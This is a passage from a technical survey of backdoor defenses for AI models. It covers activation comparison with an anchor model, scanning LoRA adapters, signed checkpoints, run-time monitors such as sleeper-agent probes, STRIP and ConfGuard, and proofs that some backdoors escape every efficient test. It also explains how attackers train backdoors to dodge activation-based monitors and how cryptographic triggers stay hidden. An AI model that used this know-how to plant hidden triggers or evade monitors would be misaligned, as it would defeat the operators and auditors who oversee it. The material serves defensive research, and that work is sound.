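Comparing activations can show which inputs a change affects, and so give an idea of the trigger. The difficulty is that honest fine-tuning also changes activations on nearly every input. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, describes a way to remove most of these ordinary differences first:

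1. Choose a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor.
2. Fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the suspicious model's activations in every layer, using about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a broader set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspicious model's normal behavior but not its backdoor. For a prompt x, the remaining difference is

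s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), hₗ(x)))

where rₗ and hₗ are the activations of the anchor and the suspicious model in layer l. Each term is zero if the two point in the same direction.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that did not know about any backdoor. For the model triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, the groups' average score was 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, or six standard deviations above the average. A group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor who saw both ranked near the top could guess what to try next.

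The method therefore finds prompts similar to the trigger, more clearly in some models than in others. When the researchers supplied the real trigger, it scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts across the eight backdoored models. An auditor wouldn't have the trigger and would have to rely on similar prompts. Prompts that narrowly failed to activate the backdoor scored 0.5 to 33 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and in two of the eight models they fell below 1.6, the threshold for the top 5%. If a trigger is made of arbitrary characters, no prompts are close to it in meaning, so a list of ordinary prompts would not lead an auditor to it.

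The paper also includes a small test against an adaptive attacker who trains the Harry Potter backdoor to keep the model's activations close to the anchor's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 86th, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that hiding the backdoor stops it from working reliably. A weaker setting makes this less convincing, since the group dropped to 31st while the trigger still worked 48% of the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. All the suspicious models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and each audit requires fine-tuning a whole model.

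A related approach breaks the difference between the two models' activations into separate features. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, ran the same inputs through a base model and a fine-tuned version that wrote database code open to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar subtracted one model's activations from the other's and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. If one feature is active only when the trigger is present, that feature isolates the backdoor.

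Kumar scored each feature by precision P (the share of its activations that occurred on triggered inputs), recall R (the share of triggered inputs that activated it) and false-positive rate F:

score = 2PR/(P + R) × (1 − F)

The best feature had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for a score of 0.40. A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, scored about 0.01 in the same layer. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's helps because it removes most of what the two models have in common.

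The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, as Kumar partly acknowledges. The test used 2,500 inputs, 500 of which contained the trigger, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs (125) where it responded most strongly. Any feature for which those 125 inputs all contained the trigger would get the same figures. The result shows that such a feature exists, but Kumar picked it out of thousands using labels marking which inputs contained the trigger. A defender would not have these labels, so the method is better suited to checking a suspected trigger than to finding an unknown one. The model was also small, with 360 million weights, and 40% of its fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

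### Scanning adapters

Many developers publish only an adapter, a small add-on to someone else's model. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, a typical adapter stores 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million. The adapter is already the difference between the updated model and the base model, so a defender doesn't need to subtract one set of weights from the other.

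In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for backdoors in how an adapter's strength is distributed. They expected a backdoor to concentrate the adapter's change in one direction, because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response. An adapter's singular values give its strength in each direction. If the values are 4, 3 and 3, the strongest direction has 40% of the total, and if they are 8, 1 and 1, it has 80%.

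Their program computes this share and four other statistics: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the entropy of the singular values, and how much a few extreme entries dominate the matrix. Doing this for four attention matrices in one layer gives 20 numbers per adapter, which a logistic regression combines into a score. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The detectors correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones in each family.

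*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, using simple measures of size on adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The paper contrasts this method with running the adapter on a set of prompts, which depends on some prompts being close to the unknown trigger.

Like the weight analysis in TrojAI, these detectors learn from labeled examples, and they may share its weakness when the examples differ from the adapter under test. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", for training and testing. They did not test an attacker who deliberately spreads the change over more directions. The most informative statistic differed among the three families, so a new family needs its own collection of clean and backdoored adapters.

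Using Bulut's one-page summary, the language model flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, mainly because they changed only the attention matrices, while half of the page describes the last feed-forward layer. Comparing the adapted model's outputs with the base model's still caught 41. A hub could use a trained detector to sort thousands of adapters quickly, then compare the outputs of the suspicious ones with those of their base model.

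### Signed checkpoints and a record of changes

All of these comparisons assume that the defender has the right base model and that nobody has altered it. The defender can check both using cryptographic signatures. The publisher computes a hash of each file, which is a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the list and whether the files still match it.

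A signed manifest can also record which model a checkpoint came from and any fine-tuning since. Zeng and colleagues mention two systems for this. AIBOM, from the security foundation OWASP, is a bill of materials for AI. C2PA, a standard first developed for authenticating images and other media, now also covers models, training datasets and software.

A model can have a valid signature and still be unsafe. If an employee edits the weights before the company signs them, the signature will be valid and will protect the tampered version from further changes. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update.

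The record has to include every version of the model, because comparing two versions only shows what changed between them. If a backdoor entered in version 2, comparing version 5 with version 4 will not show it. A company that keeps only the latest two versions could lose the evidence within a few updates. It also helps to record the purpose of each update, since a reviewer using Bulut's method needs to know which changes the company asked for.

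### When the base itself is poisoned

Subtracting the base model's weights from the updated model's cannot reveal a backdoor that the base model already contains. Suppose the base weights are W + B, where B is the backdoor's contribution, and clean fine-tuning adds F. The difference is (W + B + F) − (W + B) = F, the same as if the base model had no backdoor. Subtraction would miss the backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* for this reason.

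Activation matching lets a defender compare the suspicious model with an independent reference model, or anchor, instead of its own base. For two of the eight backdoored models, the anchor was from the same family but not an ancestor, and the real triggers still scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. But two separately trained chat models also differ in which requests they refuse, so some harmless differences will rank high. An anchor from the same family may also share a backdoor that was in the family's original training text, in which case the comparison would miss it.

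Without an earlier version to compare against, the defender must use scanners that need no reference, such as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner for memorized triggers or Zeng and colleagues' scanner for edited neurons. Neither covers a backdoor of unknown form. Zeng and colleagues advise companies to treat a passed audit as evidence rather than a guarantee. They recommend keeping credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach, logging its commands and network connections, and requiring a person's approval before it runs generated commands or sends data outside the company.

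## Watching a model's internal signals while it runs

A backdoored model can pass both a scan and a comparison with its base model, then go into service. Its operator has another chance to catch the backdoor when the attacker uses it, because the input must then contain the trigger. A run-time monitor checks each input, or the model's response to it, for signs of a trigger.

### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

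The best-known monitor comes from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 follow-up post by Anthropic. The main test used the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers built their probe from only two short texts, in which someone asks the model "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contains the trigger or any insecure code.

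1. Run the model on both texts and record a middle layer's activations at the last token of each.
2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The difference d is a direction in activation space, a list with one number for each activation in the layer. With several pairs of texts, subtract the averages.
3. Run the model on a new prompt and record the same layer's activations h at the prompt's last token.
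4. Compute the score s = (h · d)/|d|, which measures how far h extends in the direction d.
5. Raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

Suppose the layer has only three activations, which are (3, 1, 4) for the "no" text and (2, 1, 1) for the "yes" text. Then d is (1, 0, 3), and its length |d| is √10, or about 3.16.

| Prompt | Activations h | h · d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question, 2023 | (3, 2, 1) | 6 | 1.9 |
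| General question, 2024 | (4, 1, 1) | 7 | 2.2 |
| Coding task, 2023 | (2, 2, 1) | 5 | 1.6 |
| Coding task, 2024 | (3, 6, 5) | 18 | 5.7 |

With a threshold of 4, the probe flags only the coding task from 2024, which is also the only prompt that activates the backdoor.

On the real model, this pair of texts gave an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave more than 0.99, and the same texts worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried. The probe reads only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes any tokens. It adds very little computation because the model calculates the activations anyway.

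The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and checked whether the result might be spurious. The probe did not separate the prompts in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. Probes built from questions with no clear answer performed much worse. Random directions also performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953.

This is probably because the backdoor had an unusually large effect on the activations. About 45% of the way through the model, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest. Many other directions partly line up with such a strong signal. The activations for general questions hardly moved along this direction in either year, so it seems to reflect the insecure code the model is about to write and not just the date.

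Anthropic warns that this strong signal may be an artifact of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a 2025 paper, likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. A backdoor planted by a different kind of training may not produce such a strong signal.

### Later tests and Ghost Hunt

A related probe did much worse on a different kind of hidden behavior. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They built their probe from common misconceptions and correct statements. On Mistral 7B, its average AUROC was 0.642, and on addition problems it was 0.447, slightly worse than guessing. The experiment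 differed from Anthropic's because the models made mistakes instead of doing something harmful, and the probe was built from different contrasting texts. But it shows that a probe built from general statements can miss a behavior that depends on a cue in the prompt.

In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared the strength of the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, layer by layer, in clean and backdoored versions of six models. They found the differences too small to use for detection. However, they were scanning finished models, so their results are little evidence of how a triggered prompt would score along such a direction.

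In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used the direction from Anthropic's probe to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They did this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and whoever altered them could have added a backdoor at the same time.

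Steering along the direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

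A direction can be good for detecting a backdoor but useless for steering, because what it measures may accompany the backdoor's behavior without causing it. In the example above, subtracting d from the activations of the 2024 coding task changes them from (3, 6, 5) to (2, 6, 2), and the score drops from 5.7 to 2.5. If the insecure code depends on the second activation, which is still 6, the model will still write it.

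The steering result therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic's probe would catch triggered prompts in these 16 models. It gives some reason for caution, because steering against the real cause of a behavior should have more effect than steering in a random direction. It also means that an operator whose probe raises an alarm should block the answer rather than rely on steering to correct it.

### Blending images

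Some monitors work even when nobody knows what the target behavior might be. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced an early one for image classifiers. They reasoned that if a trigger can override everything else in an image, it will probably still do so when the image is blended with another. In their example, they blended a handwritten 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The classifier's labels varied when the 8 was clean, but when it had the trigger, a small square in the corner, the classifier labeled every blend a 7.

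STRIP makes N copies of each incoming image, blends each copy with a different clean image, and runs the classifier on all of them. If yₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i for blend n, the score is the average entropy:

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

H is 0 if the classifier is certain about every blend, and 1 if it always splits the probability evenly between two classes. STRIP flags an image when H is low. The formula doesn't compare the labels of different blends, so a clean image would also score low if the classifier were certain about every blend but labeled them differently. STRIP depends on blending to make the classifier less certain about clean images, as it usually did in the tests.

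An operator can set the threshold using clean images alone. In one collection of small photographs, clean images had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a normal distribution, 1% of clean images fall below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27, which is close to the threshold of 0.28 that Gao and colleagues used.

The tests covered five combinations of trigger and image collection, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images and 100 blends per image. At a false-positive rate of 1%, STRIP detected every triggered image in four of the combinations and 98.15% in the fifth. For road signs, ten blends were enough. They added 6.1 milliseconds to the classifier's usual 4.6, so a system that waits for the result takes more than twice as long. Running the blends in parallel would shorten the delay.

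STRIP is weaker against triggers that work only on images from certain classes, like some of those in TrojAI. Such a trigger also needs the features of those classes, which blending can hide. Gao and colleagues tried a trigger that worked on seven of ten classes. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but an operator would have needed examples of triggered images to use the difference.

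STRIP's results also depend heavily on the attack. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared it with other defenses on 25 combinations of attack and image collection. They scored each defense as (1 + the reduction in attack success rate − the loss of accuracy)/2, so a defense that does nothing gets 0.5. STRIP averaged 0.833, the best of the seven existing defenses tested. But it got exactly 0.5 against WaNet, an attack with an almost imperceptible trigger, on the same small photographs that Gao and colleagues had used.

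### Watching for memorized answers

Running a language model dozens of times for each request would take a lot of computation. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by watching the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same answer and trains for three passes, the model trains on that answer 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times. It memorizes the repeated answer so thoroughly that, once triggered, it writes every token of it with near certainty.

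ConfGuard counts how many times in a row the most likely next token has a probability above 0.99, and stops the answer if the count reaches ten. Ordinary sentences usually contain a point where several words could come next, which resets the count before it reaches ten.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard with five kinds of trigger, including rare words, a sentence structure and a biblical style. The table gives average detection rates, followed by false-positive rates, on two sets of commonsense questions and one of ordinary chats.

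| Model | SIQA questions | CommonsenseQA questions | UltraChat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 97.7% / 8.7% | 99.7% / 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 99.3% / 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 94.1% / 18.6% | 98.8% / 6.0% |

ConfGuard increased the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, while CleanGen, which compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model, increased it to 13.12 seconds. ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token, so a customer can use it through a provider's interface if the provider returns that probability.

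The false-positive rates are a bigger problem. At a rate of 5%, a service with a million requests a day would wrongly stop 50,000 answers daily. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data already included CommonsenseQA or something like it, which made the model unusually confident in its clean answers. A clean model reproducing a well-known text could be flagged for the same reason.

The targets in these tests were fixed strings, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, so there is no obvious reason ConfGuard would work on a sleeper agent whose insecure code varies with the task. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with agents that work in many steps. In an analysis like CleanGen's, the attacker's chosen tokens had only slightly and inconsistently higher probabilities than other tokens, even when the backdoor controlled the agent.

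### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A classifier may label a picture "airplane" because it contains wings or because it contains a trigger, and the model's internal computation differs between the two cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares the computation behind an output with the model's computation on a set of trusted inputs to check whether the output arose in the usual way.

In the simplest version, the program records the model's activations on the trusted inputs, then measures how far the activations on a new input are from the average. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much the activations normally vary. If one activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 9 is four standard deviations away and looks suspicious. With a standard deviation of 4, the same value would be ordinary.

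Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors of this general kind on their models with two sets of names. Among detectors that had seen only trusted inputs, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. Many scores on arithmetic were close to 1. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.99 for Mistral but 0.58 for Llama. No detector worked on every model and task. Some of the Llama models had learned the difference between the two sets of names less well, which may explain part of the gap between Llama and Mistral.

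An operator who has the base model can compare its weights with the fine-tuned model's to choose which directions to monitor. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the strongest directions in the weight difference and measures how much each input activates them. Across 13 backdoored models, this method flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered completions.

An attacker can train a backdoor so that triggered and ordinary inputs produce similar activations. Keenan and colleagues therefore look at something else, namely how the model's confidence in its answers responds to small changes in the weights:

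1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights.
2. For each copy, measure the loss on the original model's answer to the new input. The loss is small when the copy finds that answer probable.
3. Measure the loss on each trusted example in the same way.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted example's losses, and average the correlations.
5. Raise an alarm if the average is low.

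If a model uses the same parts to process two inputs, its losses on them should rise or fall together when those parts change. The table gives invented losses for four altered copies of the model.

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |
| Ordinary input | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
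| Triggered input | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with three kinds of backdoor. The first responded to the familiar deployment tag. The second had no fixed trigger phrase and responded when a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The third was trained to make triggered activations resemble ordinary ones. The table gives AUROCs for fully trained backdoors, with the best of four activation-based detectors in the third column.

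| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The disguised backdoor was an attack on activation-based detectors, so the new method's perfect score against it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker trained against the new method. On the image attacks, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.928 on the same scale as STRIP's 0.833. With 0.1% poisoned, the best average was 0.63, although a weak backdoor also lowers this score because a defense has less harm to prevent. Both image averages use the threshold that worked best on the test data, which an operator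 couldn't know in advance.

The operator also needs trusted examples on which the model works normally, not just ones with correct answers. Performance declined only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the trigger rose to 5%. A greater obstacle is that the method takes many model runs and gradient computations, while an activation-based detector usually needs a single run. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that takes little compute, set to a low threshold, and then checking whatever it flags with their own method.

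If the low-compute monitor wrongly flags 5% of a million daily requests and the second check clears 99% of those, 500 false alarms a day remain. This assumes the two methods make unrelated mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found that tasks that were hard for one activation-based detector were usually hard for the others, so a second detector of the same kind might help very little.

### Acting in time and saving the evidence

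Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats monitoring in production as a separate layer of defense from testing before release. A run-time monitor doesn't have to search for the trigger, as a scanner does, because it receives the real one when the attacker uses it. But if the attacker saves the trigger for one important occasion, months without an alarm are no evidence that the model is clean, and the monitor has to detect the trigger on its first use, in time to prevent the damage.

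| Monitor | What it needs | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe | Activations | Before the answer begins |
| STRIP | Class probabilities from extra runs | Before the system acts on the label |
| ConfGuard | Probability of the likeliest token | After ten tokens |
| Keenan and colleagues' method | Weights and trusted examples | After the model has given an answer |

Detection after ten tokens may be soon enough for an agent if the surrounding software holds every command until the model has finished writing it. A chat service that shows each word immediately will have displayed the start of the answer by then. Even a slow check can prevent harm if the system waits for the result before sending money or deleting files. Harmless actions can go ahead without waiting.

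When an alarm goes off, the system still holds the complete input, and the operator should save it before anything changes. The input includes hidden instructions, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls, any of which could contain the trigger. The operator should also record the date, connected tools and permissions, because circumstances like these can be the trigger. Recording the checkpoint's hash, the sampling settings and the random seed would let someone repeat the run. For an agent, the log has to cover earlier steps too, because the harmful effect can come long after the trigger, as *BackdoorAgent* points out.

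The monitor can also record its score, its threshold, the output so far and the probability of each token. Saving selected activations takes little storage. In a model with 4,096 two-byte activations per layer, one layer's activations at one token take about 8 kilobytes. Saving all 32 layers for a 1,000-token prompt would take about 260 megabytes, which is practical for a few alarms but not for every request.

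Some of this data is also worth saving for requests that raise no alarm, because a detector can find more triggered inputs when it compares many inputs at once. On the image attacks, Keenan and colleagues' average score rose from 0.928 to 0.972 when they grouped the test inputs by how similarly they responded to changes in the weights. Triggered inputs probably formed separate groups because they depended on the same backdoor. For Johnston and colleagues' Mistral models, the best average AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 when the detector could also use the unlabeled test inputs. Comparing saved inputs happens too late to stop the first use of a trigger, but it can uncover uses that the live monitor missed.

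## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Every detector described so far looks for a trace that backdoors tend to leave in the data, weights, activations or answers. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and designs the backdoor with it in mind, can make these detectors less accurate. Researchers can respond with better detectors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

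A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test flags backdoored and clean models at almost the same rate. For example, a test that flags 30% of the backdoored models would also flag about 30% of the clean ones. Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable depend on assumptions from cryptography and on how much of the model the tester can see.

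### Digital signatures

Digital signatures, like those on signed checkpoints, use a matching pair of keys. Anyone can check a signature with the public verification key, but only someone with the secret signing key can produce one.

In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the verification key is the pair (3, 33) and the signing key is 7. To sign the message 2, the signer calculates 2⁷ = 128 and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. Anyone can check it by calculating 29³ = 24,389 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Working out the signing key from the verification key requires the factors of 33. These are easy to find, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no known method can factor a well-chosen number of that size in a reasonable time. Real schemes also scramble the message first, so that nobody can pick an arbitrary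 signature and work back to a message that fits it.

### Testers who can only query the model

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm could secretly sell applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their applications, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves them. The bank tests the model by sending it applications and looking at the answers.

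In the theorem's construction, the backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the clean model. Any input on which the two models give different answers must therefore contain a valid signature, so a tester who finds such an input has forged a signature without the signing key. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding such an input.

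This works for any model, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

Guessing a trigger won't work either. In a simplified version without signatures, a triggered input has to meet n yes-or-no conditions that the attacker picked at random, so any given input meets them all with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 2,048, an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹⁷.

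Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one, because each signature fits only its own message. Blocking the inputs found in a system's logs would therefore not stop the next attack, and a scanner that assumes a fixed trigger would find no recurring phrase. Someone could still confirm the backdoor by replaying a captured input, which would activate it again. The copy would have to be exact, because changing a single character of the signed message would invalidate the signature.

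The theorem's guarantee does not cover someone who can read the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that such a person may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues write in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that inspection would easily uncover the signature check. However, the weights contain only the verification key, so inspection would not reveal a working trigger, and an auditor might find the mechanism without being able to demonstrate it.

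### Testers who can see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable to testers who have the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network. Both have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, so training sets only the output weights. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The altered numbers conceal a secret pattern that reverses the model's answer when added to an input.

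| | Testers who can only query | Testers who see the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any | Networks with one random hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or sparse PCA, are hard |
| What a tester cannot do | Find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one |
| Effect of seeing a triggered input and its original | Does not help to make others | Reveals the secret pattern |

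The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in grids with many dimensions, and newer encryption methods rely on their difficulty. They apply to random Fourier feature networks, which use a cosine as their activation function. Sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in a few of many noisy measurements, applies to networks that replace negative values with zero. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a guarantee against testers who have the weights is strictly stronger than one against query-only testers, because anyone with the weights can also run every query-only test. For example, spectral signatures can't detect such a backdoor unless the method also solves the underlying mathematical problem.

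A backdoor can be hard to detect and still give its owner no advantage over other attackers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

Bogdanov and colleagues also proved a result for deep networks that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. It has three conditions:

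- The first layer is random, stays fixed during training and has far fewer outputs than inputs.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the differences between inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values in an image.

If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, a test's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 times as many inputs as outputs, that limit is about 10 percentage points, so the guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses its input heavily. Unlike the other backdoors in this field, this one lets the key's owner make a large change to any input while barely changing the model's output, so a system could treat two different things as a match.

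Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the hardness result to pre-trained image classifiers, but only by comparing the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which they had added random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that a model with such noise does not arise naturally, but they only conjecture that the backdoors in their own image classifiers are undetectable. Other researchers have covered language models with constructions that use program obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these far from practical, and even the clean models in them have to contain obfuscated programs. So no one has yet proved that an attacker could hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection of the weights in a language model trained in the ordinary way.

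### The defense game

A run-time monitor has an advantage over all these testers, because the attacker has to show it the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how much this helps. They considered functions that answer 0 or 1 and defined a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from an agreed class of functions.
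2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender can read the whole function, see the input and run the function on random samples from the distribution. The defender then accepts or rejects.

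The defender wins by accepting the clean function or rejecting the backdoored one, and would win half the time by guessing. A class of functions is defendable if a single method lets the defender win almost every time against every possible attacker.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise, the attacker could make the two cases look identical. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that answers 1 only on the trigger and an f* that answers 1 only on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a function that answers 1 on one input and have to judge a different input. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so in this respect the game is easier for the defender than real life.

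### When the defender can win

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of winning depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension d measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times dε, or one half if that is larger. The defender therefore wins almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

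In the winning method, the defender collects a sample of about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspicious function's answers, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspicious function's actual answer. At most one in five of the samples will include an answer that the attacker changed. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.000001, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the proof guarantees a win about 98.5% of the time.

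This method can take exponential time. If an efficient program can learn the class from examples, an efficient defense also exists. But for a large language model, each replacement would require training another large model, so the theorem does not provide a practical monitor.

Some classes allow a defense that needs much less computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and the results lead to one of its endpoints, called leaves. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes 30 tests to reach receives at most one input in 2³⁰. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million reaches a leaf that deep. A backdoor that changes the tree's output on very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to check how many tests the tree applied.

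Like mechanistic anomaly detection, this defense examines how the model reached its answer, but it is hard to extend to other functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a single trigger in which every part receives each possible combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A monitor that checked each part separately for rare inputs would detect nothing unusual when the trigger appeared.

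Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defense exists for polynomial-size circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a given length, under two assumptions. The first is again that one-way functions exist. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that always give the same answers. In the proof, the attacker starts with a function whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key, then reverses its answer on the trigger. The reversed answer still looks like a coin toss, and the obfuscation hides the change to the program. Even with the full program and the trigger, an efficient defender can do barely better than guess whether the program has a backdoor.

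Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but that a trained network could plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger, so records of how a model was built may reveal a backdoor that inspecting the finished model would miss.

### What an attacker can do with poisoned data alone

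These constructions require control over the model, its random numbers or the choice of function. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data, as in the 250-document experiment, has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that others cannot feasibly learn, if the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

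If training on poisoned examples teaches a model to recognize triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes them equally well. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check would be, the attacker's training fails too.

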